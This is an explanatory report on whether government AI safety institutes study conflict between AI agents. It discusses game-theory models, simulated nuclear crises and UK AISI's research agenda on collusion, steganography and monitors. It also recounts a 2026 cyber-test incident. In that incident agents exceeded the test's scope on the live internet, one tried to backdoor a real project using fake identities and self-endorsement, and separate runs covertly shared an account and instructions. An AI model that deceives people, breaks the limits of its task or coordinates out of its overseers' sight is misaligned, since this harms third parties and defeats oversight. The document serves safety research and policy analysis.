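# How government AI safety institutes treat conflict between AI agents in their research and testing

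## What is a conflict evaluation, and which government bodies could run one?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced AI models, mostly for dangers to public safety and national security. Britain set up the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia followed within about two years. The European Union gave similar work to a regulator. The institutes' staff usually test one model at a time, for example to see whether it can break into a computer network or will help a user commit fraud. But companies now use AI agents to book, buy, negotiate and write software on someone's behalf, and these agents increasingly encounter others that work for someone else. How agents behave towards each other, including whether they end up in conflict, is a different question from how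 each behaves alone.

### Agents, principals and three kinds of failure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools and reacts to the results over many steps. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if they communicate, share an environment or affect each other's results. Such a system can have a single principal, as when a company splits a programming job among ten agents. It is multi-principal if its agents serve different principals. Conflict mostly arises in multi-principal systems, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent.

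*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three "failure modes" in multi-agent systems: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It distinguishes them by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible objectives fail to act together well. For example, driving is safe when everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not when drivers mix the two. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, training one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

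Conflict requires objectives that differ but are not wholly opposed. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty and nobody can get a table, although one booking each would have suited everyone better. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in such a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. For testing, it is easier to use a slightly narrower definition, in which conflict occurs when agents with differing objectives harm each other or third parties although an outcome better for all of them was available. This definition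 excludes ordinary competition, such as losing an auction to a higher bidder.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group have reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and one study found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues, who cite the study, take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices up at drivers' expense.

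A security attack is different from a conflict between agents. An outsider who hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a web page can do great damage even if the agents' own objectives don't clash. Hammond and colleagues therefore list multi-agent security as one of seven "risk factors" that can underlie the failures, along with factors such as private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments. Attacks and conflicts are easy to confuse in practice, because an agent that sabotages a rival and an agent under an attacker's control may leave similar traces in a log.

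There are two reasons to distinguish conflict from related problems. First, Hammond and colleagues expect much miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, so greater ability may make the result worse. Second, alignment, in the sense of an agent faithfully serving its principal, does not remove the problem, because two perfectly loyal agents can still fight if their principals' interests diverge.

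### Testing what a group tends to do

Evaluators distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability evaluation tries to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes more than 80 automated cyber capability evaluations, plus sessions in which experts look for the limits of a model's skill. A propensity evaluation lets a model choose among several actions and records which one it takes. In an example from the same agenda, the institute gives a range of models requests for help with crimes and has another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. It interprets a high share of substantial replies as a high propensity to comply.

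A conflict evaluation puts agents with partly opposed objectives together and measures threats, escalation, retaliation, sabotage or failed bargains. It is a propensity test because the agents could have acted differently, and it tests a group because no single agent's behaviour determines the outcome. But a bargain can also fail because one side lacks the capability to work out that a better deal exists. A careful evaluator would therefore first check that each agent can find the better deal when asked for it directly, to avoid mistaking incompetence for belligerence.

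The prisoner's dilemma shows why solo tests cannot replace the group test. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the most common payoffs in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, a study of tournaments in the repeated game.

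Suppose two agents play many rounds of a game using tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose also that each agent mistakenly makes the opposite of its intended move in 1 round out of 100. If each agent is tested alone against a scripted partner that always cooperates, it copies that partner, cooperates in 99% of rounds and passes the test.

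*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) explains that when two tit-for-tat players face each other, a single mistake can make them alternate, with one defecting while the other cooperates and then the reverse. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lock both into defection until a third mistake occurs.

The long-run frequencies follow from a short calculation. Write C for cooperate and D for defect, with the first agent's move first. Without errors, each joint outcome has exactly one successor: CC leads to CC, CD to DC, DC to CD, and DD to DD. With an error rate *e*, the intended successor occurs with probability (1 − *e*)², each of the two outcomes that differ from it in one move occurs with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and the outcome that differs in both moves occurs with probability *e*². Now pick any one outcome and add up the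 chances of arriving there from each of the four:

(1 − *e*)² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) + *e*² = 1

If the four outcomes are equally frequent in one round, they are equally frequent in the next. Errors can lead from any outcome to any other, so no other long-run pattern is possible. Mutual cooperation therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

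The error rate drops out of that result. A pair that slips once in a million rounds ends up in the same place as a pair that slips once in a hundred, only much later. In round *n* each agent cooperates with probability (1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2, independently of the other, which for an error rate of 1% gives these values:

| Round | Both cooperate | Average payoff in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2.99 |
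| 10 | 83% | 2.90 |
| 50 | 47% | 2.58 |
| 100 | 32% | 2.38 |
| 200 | 26% | 2.27 |
| Long run | 25% | 2.25 |

An evaluator who stops after ten rounds will see two agents that get along well, so the length of a conflict evaluation affects its result.

Solo tests can even rank agents backwards. Another well-known rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) tabulates its moves. This agent does badly against the scripted cooperator. Its first accidental defection earns 5 points, so it keeps defecting until the next accident, and over a long test it cooperates in only half the rounds. Yet two such agents return to mutual cooperation two rounds after an accidental defection, and at a 1% error rate they both cooperate about 96% of the time. The rule does have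 a serious weakness, since a player who always defects can exploit it. Yi and colleagues' criteria for a good strategy include recovering cooperation with a copy of itself and preventing any opponent from exploiting it repeatedly, but a test against a single scripted cooperator checks neither.

The tit-for-tat example shows that two agents can each pass a test alone and still fail as a pair. Agents built on language models don't simply play tit-for-tat, though. They can talk, and an apology after a slip might stop the spiral at once.

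### What simulated crises have found

Academic researchers have already run something close to conflict evaluations on language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes simulations in which eight agents each controlled a fictional nation. Some of these nations were content with the world order, and others wanted to change it. All eight agents in a simulation ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. On each of 14 simulated days, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike, and could send each other private messages. A separate model described the consequences, and the researchers scored the actions for severity.

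All five models showed some escalation, even from a neutral start, and jumps in escalation were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases an agent launched a nuclear weapon. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the prompts probably affected the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about how such agents would act in general.

Later work supports that warning. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the neutral scenario with one small open model, Mistral-7B. When they added a short instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. That seems too strong, since they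 tested a single model with ten runs per condition, and some escalation remained in every condition. But the narrower finding matters for anyone designing a conflict evaluation, because it shows that the tendency being measured depends on the model's instructions and settings as well as the model itself. Elbaum and Panter also note that the simulation does not record how well each nation achieved its own objectives. Without that record, an evaluator can count hostile acts but cannot show that everyone ended up worse off than necessary, which is what separates conflict from hard bargaining.

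Newer models still escalate in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts or threats. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Deadlines changed behaviour drastically. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

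Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was a mistake, much as in the repeated game above. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war, an accident had escalated an already extreme choice to that level. The study is a single-author preprint with few games, and its deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their separate effect is uncertain. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless.

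*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest recent test in this area, but it is not a conflict evaluation, because it tested each model alone, with no opponent to respond. The researchers asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, and asked every version of every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state they advised was North Korea. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A test of several models together would have the same instability, so a handful of simulated crises would be weak evidence of what the group tends to do.

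### The government bodies

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a government taskforce with initial funding of £100 million. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but kept the abbreviation AISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It describes itself as the largest government team in the world for this kind of research. AISI tests models before and after their release, but it relies on developers' cooperation because it has no statutory power to demand a model.

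The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards and does not regulate. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and shifted its mandate to focus on voluntary standards and demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

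The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission created it in early 2024 and planned for a staff of more than 140. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

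The other five bodies are younger or smaller:

- Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for digital policy.
- Singapore gave the role in May 2024 to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University.
- The Canadian AI Safety Institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.
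- South Korea launched its institute the same month within a state electronics research laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis but leaves enforcement to the science ministry.
- Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million and a start planned for early 2026. It advises existing regulators, who keep the powers of enforcement.

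These five do research, testing and advisory work, and they need the developer's consent to see a model before its release. A conflict evaluation that sets one company's unreleased agent against another's therefore requires both companies to agree, and only the EU could try to compel them. All eight jurisdictions belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which their institutes also run joint tests.

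## What does the UK institute's research agenda say about interacting agents?

The AI Security Institute's research agenda, published on 6 May 2025, describes the current and planned work of most of its teams. Several passages discuss multiple AI agents, covering agents that collude against the people overseeing them, agents that destabilise markets, and teams of agents that perform better than a single one. No passage covers agents that threaten each other, escalate a dispute or fail to reach a bargain that would have suited both.

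### Six risk domains and the criteria behind them

The institute studies six kinds of risk:

- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to attack computer systems.
- **Dual-use science:** misuse of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks. The agenda gives no details of this work.
- **Criminal misuse:** people using AI for other crimes, such as embezzlement.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
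- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge once AI is in wide use across the economy and society.
- **Human influence:** AI that manipulates, deceives or imperceptibly steers people.

Two other teams work on measurement in general. Three more work on remedies: safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and alignment.

The AI Security Institute uses four criteria to prioritise risks: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm, whether it threatens national security, whether the most advanced AI capabilities make it much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the remedies. The institute joins the first two criteria with "or" in one place and "and" in another. If thousands of purchasing agents kept locking each other out of a market, the harm could be widespread without endangering national security,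 so it would clearly qualify only under "or". The institute seems to apply "or", since its list of societal risks includes economic instability caused by changes in the labour market.

Conflict between agents could plausibly meet all four criteria. Hammond and colleagues expect that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, and a government institute can ask several companies for unreleased models, which a university usually can't. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a technology trade association's summary, says the institute concentrates on research that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing. This counts both for and against studying conflict, because academics already run simulated crises, but with models that anyone can use. The criteria alone therefore don't explain why conflict is missing.

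### Collusion and hidden coordination

The AI Security Institute's Autonomous Systems team is responsible for most of its planned research on interacting agents. The team wants to know when restrictions on communication between AI systems fail. It is concerned that agents working inside an AI company could coordinate an attack even if the company has barred them from communicating. It plans to use Schelling games, in which players succeed if they make the same choice without communicating, and steganography tests, in which a model tries to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

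A simple Schelling game shows what such a test would measure. Suppose two agents each pick one of ten words and succeed if the words match. If both pick at random, they match 10% of the time. If both pick the same favourite 70% of the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining nine words, they match with probability

0.7² + 9 × (0.3 / 9)² = 0.50

Models now coordinate successfully half the time without exchanging messages. Two copies of the same model are likely to prefer the same options, so a high score shows that they can coordinate but is weak evidence that they are inclined to. The institute therefore lists these coordination tests under capability evaluations.

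The agenda includes a Schelling game, in which both players want the same thing, but nothing like the test of bargaining that a small change to the payoffs would create. Suppose two agents choose between options A and B, and both get 0 if they choose differently. If both choose A, the first agent gets 2 points and the second gets 1, and if both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. Each agent now has a reason to insist on its own favourite. If one agent insists with probability *p*, the other expects *p* points from yielding and 2(1 − *p*) points from insisting, and these are equal when *p* = 2/3. If both agents insist two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. But they agree in only 4/9 of games and average 2/3 of a point each, while even the less favoured agent would get 1 point from an agreement.

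The Autonomous Systems team also plans to study collusion between an AI system and an automated monitor, typically a second AI model that checks the first one's actions and flags suspicious ones. Such a test would measure how often the monitor fails to flag behaviour that it should. The team had already built a related evaluation, in which an AI system does a legitimate task while trying to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) without a language model judge detecting it.

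The Control team works on defences against collusion. It expects to develop "anti-collusion mitigations", such as rewording messages, which can destroy hidden signals. It would use ControlArena, a set of open-source test environments that imitate an AI company's infrastructure, to measure whether these mitigations make sabotage harder to carry out unnoticed.

In all this work, the danger is that agents cooperate. An agent that refused every offer to cooperate would look safe in these tests but could do badly in a conflict evaluation, where failure to cooperate causes the harm.

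### Unstable markets and teams of agents

The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team has a different interest in groups of agents. The risks it plans to model include "instability in markets or communications resulting from multiple AI agents interacting". No other passage in the agenda extends as plainly to agents with different principals, since a market has buyers and sellers. The team was new in 2025, and its methods are mostly observational: data collection on how businesses and individuals use AI, interviews, case studies and field observation.

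Instability and conflict only partly overlap. Trading agents that all sell on the same signal can crash a price without any hostility between them. Two agents can retaliate against each other for months while wider market prices stay stable. A researcher who tracked only price swings would notice the crash but miss the retaliation.

The Capabilities Post-Training team tries to get the best possible performance out of a model so that the institute doesn't underestimate it. It plans more analysis of multi-agent systems because they may reveal "emergent behaviours, agent coordination and interactions" that a single agent would not. The stated purpose is to understand how to draw out a model's performance, though the quoted phrase could also include conflict. The obvious measure of performance is how much more often a group of agents completes a task than one agent does. Such a group normally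 has a single principal. If its members obstructed each other, the evaluator would see a lower score and might never look for the cause.

### Opposition without conflict

Elsewhere in the agenda, the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team describes a game in which AI systems can oppose each other or people. A detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. People and AI systems can play either role, and the team uses the game to measure how well AI can deceive people and read their intentions.

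The Alignment team is interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The team hopes debate will let people reward honest answers to questions too complex for them to check directly. One known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so convoluted that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to refute it.

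The players in a debate cannot both gain by settling, because one wins and the other loses. The same is true of the detective game when one player is lying. Both are therefore poor tests of conflict, which requires an available outcome that is better for everyone.

The institute's planned propensity evaluations don't cover conflict between agents either. The Autonomous Systems team wants to measure whether models tend to preserve themselves, engage in "instrumental behaviour" (such as acquiring resources as a means to some other goal), subvert controls, or try to cause catastrophic harm directly. These all concern a model's behaviour towards people or its overseers, so an agent that threatened a competitor's agent during a negotiation could still score well. The words "conflict", "bargaining", "negotiation" and "retaliation" do not appear in the agenda. "Escalating" appears once, about misuse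 getting out of control, and "threat" refers to such things as criminals, hackers and dangers to national security.

### What the silence can prove

The AI Security Institute says that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives", because the work is sensitive. It also describes its lists of planned research as samples. The institute may therefore study conflict between agents even if the agenda does not mention it.

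The agenda's silence about a sizeable programme on conflict between AI agents is evidence that the institute has none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the institute would have been to mention one. Suppose a reader started out thinking there was a 50% chance that such a programme existed. If the institute would have had a 70% chance of mentioning it, the silence lowers that probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 1), or 23%. If the chance of a mention were only 5%, the probability falls only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or 49%.

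These numbers are only illustrative, but the higher chance of a mention seems right for ordinary civilian research. The institute published its interest in steganography and in collusion with monitors, and tests of how shopping agents negotiate are hardly more sensitive. The lower chance fits secret work on military crises. The institute's partners include the Ministry of Defence's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and these partners would have good reason to keep such work out of a public document. The agenda is therefore fairly good evidence against a civilian programme on conflict, but almost no evidence about a secret military one.

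The omission can also affect outside research, even if the institute studies conflict in private. The institute said it published the agenda partly to encourage other organisations to research these areas and to motivate funding for that work. A researcher who consulted the agenda for topics the British government wanted studied would have found collusion but not conflict.

### Published work since May 2025

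*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a companion post the AI Security Institute published the day after the agenda, says the team focuses on AI systems that are not under human control and autonomously pursue a course of action that could cause egregious harm. Two loyal agents whose principals disagree fall outside that description, since each is doing what its principal wants.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. It covers cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. It has no results on agents that negotiate, compete, fight or collude. The lack of results on collusion is more surprising, because the institute had announced plans to test for it seven months earlier. The chapter on loss of control concentrates on self-replication and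 sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). The institute says the report leaves out some of its methods, so unpublished results on collusion may exist.

The report comes closest to covering interacting agents in a study of the tools that agents use in finance. The institute searched 27,899 listings of servers that connect AI systems to outside tools, picked out more than 1,000 public ones for financial work, and sorted these into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let an agent carry out actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. The rise was sharpest in the last month. This trend is relevant to the market instability mentioned in the agenda, because agents can hardly disrupt a market if they cannot act in it. But the institute counted what the tools allow, based partly on their publishers'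 descriptions, and did not observe agents using them or dealing with each other.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as shared evidence for policy decisions and for work with AI developers. Officials who relied on the report would have learned a good deal about what single models can do but nothing about how agents behave toward each other. The AI Security Institute promised regular editions, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no second edition in entries up to 26 October 2026.

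That list doesn't show a newer research agenda either. In June 2026 the institute's website still carried the 2025 text, which describes Societal Resilience as a new activity for 2025. The institute's work has changed since then. Its posts now carry labels such as Red Team and Model Transparency, which don't match the teams in the agenda, and in spring 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 agent tools that goes well beyond finance. None of the titles or summaries in the list mentions bargaining or conflict between agents, though a summary of a sentence or two can leave out a lot. The AI Security Institute's home page in November 2026 describes the technical research in similarly general terms, as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing solutions such as safeguards, alignment and control.

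### Grants to outside researchers

The institute has shown more interest in how agents treat each other through its grants than through its own research plans. It opened the Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024, before its change of name, to study risks from AI's use across society. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, rising to £8.5 million. In its call for proposals, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the institute asked how different models, potentially operating as agents, could interact "in the wild" and what risks could emerge. The question is broad enough to include conflict, though the call does not mention it.

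More than 300 applications came in. External reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the 20 winners in April 2025, each with a grant of up to £200,000. One of the themes was how agents interact, including how "competition or collusion might emerge without designer intent". Going by their titles, three projects deal with the behaviour of agents towards each other:

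| Researchers | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay B. Cohen | Edinburgh | How AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games, and how to improve that behaviour |
| Syed A. R. Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami and Maryam Hafeez | Leeds | How AI agents in telecommunications make strategic decisions and cooperate |
| Yali Du | King's College London | How well groups of generative agents cooperate |

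The Edinburgh project looks closest to a conflict evaluation, but its title isn't enough to confirm that it is one, because a competitive game can be a pure contest, like chess, or one in which both players can lose. The other two projects concern cooperation, and a test of cooperation between agents with different objectives also records when cooperation breaks down. Several other winners study AI agents, such as agents that operate a computer or assist judges, but judging by their titles, they don't seem to focus on how agents treat each other.

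The institute may have left conflict between agents out of the agenda because it regarded competition between agents as an early-stage topic that universities could explore with small grants. Its change of name from Safety to Security is a less likely explanation, because it announced these three grants in April 2025, after the change and a month before it published the agenda. The institute expected the projects to produce findings within about 12 months, but its list of posts up to the end of October 2026 includes no announcement of results from them.

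The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, offers universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. The institute's description of the fund refers to failures and misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and to attackers who manipulate AI systems or get around their safeguards. It doesn't mention interacting agents. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, mentions both conflict and threats. Teams could still have proposed a conflict evaluation to the Challenge Fund, because the institute also welcomes other topics relevant to safe and secure AI. Its grants page does not name the funded projects.

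In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first group of 60 projects and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If the Edinburgh, Leeds and King's projects each received the full £200,000, they cost £600,000 together, or about 2% of that amount. The UK government says the Alignment Project aims to understand and reduce risks such as unintended autonomous behaviour and loss of control. Some of the 60 projects may still study interacting agents, since a group of agents can also escape human control.

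## What has the UK institute found when agents in its tests interacted?

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) most detailed published evidence about how agents treat each other came from a test with a different purpose. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well individual agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had not planned for the agents to meet, but some came across each other's work on the public internet, shared an account and exchanged instructions. The episode shows that agents in separate tests can cooperate without being told to, but it is weak evidence about how often they would, and almost no evidence about what they would do if their objectives clashed.

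### The cyber tests of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent attacks over many steps, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, on virtual machines isolated from its other systems. To measure the models' full capability, it gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Companies do not offer these models to the public with this combination of settings.

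On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour and then reviewed all 122. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents had taken a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
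|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures don't support a ranking of the models. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, and *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that AISI has not established that it tested the models under matching conditions.

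That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it mistook for a route into the simulated network. It used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code after a member of the public warned about it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The agent posted from a second account to vouch for its own code, then used its first account to thank the second for its "independent verification", so the exchange looked like two parties working together. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, summarised it as "a second agent" reviewing the code, although he quotes AISI's statement that the agent had created a second account. Anyone who studies interaction between agents from public traces could make the same mistake and count one agent's deception as collusion between two.

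### How separate runs came to share an account

The real interaction began in a different Mythos 5 run. According to The Hacker News, the agent in that run was using GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to send commands to malicious programs. It placed the same malicious installer in 145 repositories and publicly posted an access token for its account, which works much like a password. Agents in three other runs found the token and used the account. One of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model.

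The first agent left a file with rules of etiquette for the others, though it could have replaced the token and locked them out. It asked them to mind the account's limit on requests to GitHub, which they all shared, and to pass on any solutions they had found. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes the shared repository as a message board where agents left each other credentials and operating instructions. GitHub eventually suspended the account.

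AISI confirms that one agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and material it had left behind, and that later agents followed up. AISI calls this collaboration between independent agents and lists it among the four most significant behaviours in the incident.

Accounts of AISI's longer technical report disagree about why the token was public. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent leaked it so that other agents in the same test could use it. The Hacker News and NeuralTrust, another security company, describe the leak as part of the agent's own system for sending commands. If iTnews is right, the agent sought partners it had never encountered. In the other version, it may have started cooperating only after other agents appeared.

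It is also unclear how the other agents found the token. One plausible explanation is that they were all working on similar challenges and searched for similar things. The agent behind the attack on the open-source project had searched for keywords from the theme of its cyber range. Agents that search for the same words will find the same pages, including any that another agent has left. This would resemble the Schelling games in AISI's research agenda.

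AISI already knew that agents could learn a lot from traces in their surroundings. In April 2026 it reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

According to NeuralTrust, the later agents sometimes took the account's owner for a "competitor" in the same challenge and sometimes recognised it as another instance of themselves. An agent that believed it had found a rival could have changed the token or deleted the rival's files, but the published accounts describe no such sabotage. AISI saw only summaries of the models' reasoning, as The Hacker News notes, so an agent's use of the word "competitor" may be weak evidence of what drove its behaviour.

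### Cooperation without a comparison

The agents had little reason to work against each other. Two companies made the models, but all the agents had the same principal, AISI, and nothing in AISI's description suggests that one agent's success would have counted against another. The episode is closer to collusion than conflict, because the agents' cooperation went against the interests of people outside the group. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity broke its terms of service, and AISI needed each run to measure one agent's ability. However, there is no sign that the agents shared the account to mislead AISI.

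The limit on requests is an exception, because it gave the agents partly opposed interests. Each could get more done by sending more requests, but if they all did, the account would reach its limit and they would all have to wait. This is a small version of the restaurant problem, in which every assistant books every table. The first agent's rules were meant to prevent the agents from reaching the limit, but AISI's post doesn't mention whether the others complied. An evaluator could use this situation to test for conflict by tightening the limit until the agents could all finish only by taking turns, then recording whether any of them hoarded requests or shut the others out.

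Without such a comparison, the first agent's generosity has several possible explanations. It may tend to cooperate with other agents. It may have expected to gain from their solutions. Or it may have kept the token because replacing it would have cut the agent off from its own malicious programs. To tell these apart, AISI would have needed runs in which the agent could replace the token without losing access to those programs, and others in which the newcomers had nothing to offer. It had no such runs because it had not set out to study agents in groups.

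There were also only three encounters. Suppose the three newcomers acted independently, each was equally likely to sabotage the account's owner, and any sabotage would have been detected. Even if each had a 63% chance of sabotaging the owner, all three would behave peacefully about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three peaceful encounters therefore can't rule out a sabotage rate as high as 63% by the usual 95% standard. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because all three newcomers dealt with the same account and may have read the same rules.

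Sharing between runs can also distort a capability evaluation, which normally treats each run as a separate measurement. Suppose an evaluator does 40 runs one after another, and each has a 5% chance of solving the challenge unaided. The first agent to succeed posts its solution, and every later agent finds it. Run number *i* then fails only if it and all the runs before it would have failed unaided, so its chance of success is

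1 − 0.95ⁱ

The average over the 40 runs is 59%, almost twelve times the true figure. The effect on AISI's results was probably much smaller, because only three of the other 121 runs are known to have used the token. Even if all three had obtained a perfect solution this way, a success rate of 5% would have risen to only about 7%. AISI's post doesn't mention any run that solved the challenge with another's help. Still, on 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Copying between runs would be harder to spot than most cheating, because a reviewer would have to compare two transcripts.

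AISI's research agenda raises the possibility that agents will coordinate even when a company has barred them from communicating. The July tests don't show this, because AISI had left the agents' internet access open. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. The tests show that putting agents on separate machines doesn't stop them from interacting if they can all write to the same website. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar case from earlier that month, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face.

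### AISI's explanation and the changes it made

AISI thinks the agents acted as they did mainly to complete the task. They were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, but some agents broke rules even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

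This explains why agents might look for help outside the simulated network, including in another agent's account, but not why that agent welcomed them.

AISI seems to have discovered the account sharing only because of the other Mythos 5 run. Tor traffic from that run led staff to the attack on the open-source project, and they then checked the remaining runs for anything similar. According to NSFOCUS, they reviewed more than 212,000 messages, about 1,700 per run.

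AISI has since changed how it runs such tests. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges, and AISI is building controls over which parts of the network an agent can reach. The Hacker News reports that AISI had put off work on a list of permitted sites since April while it prioritised building harder ranges. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It has searched roughly 40,000 past test samples for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR.

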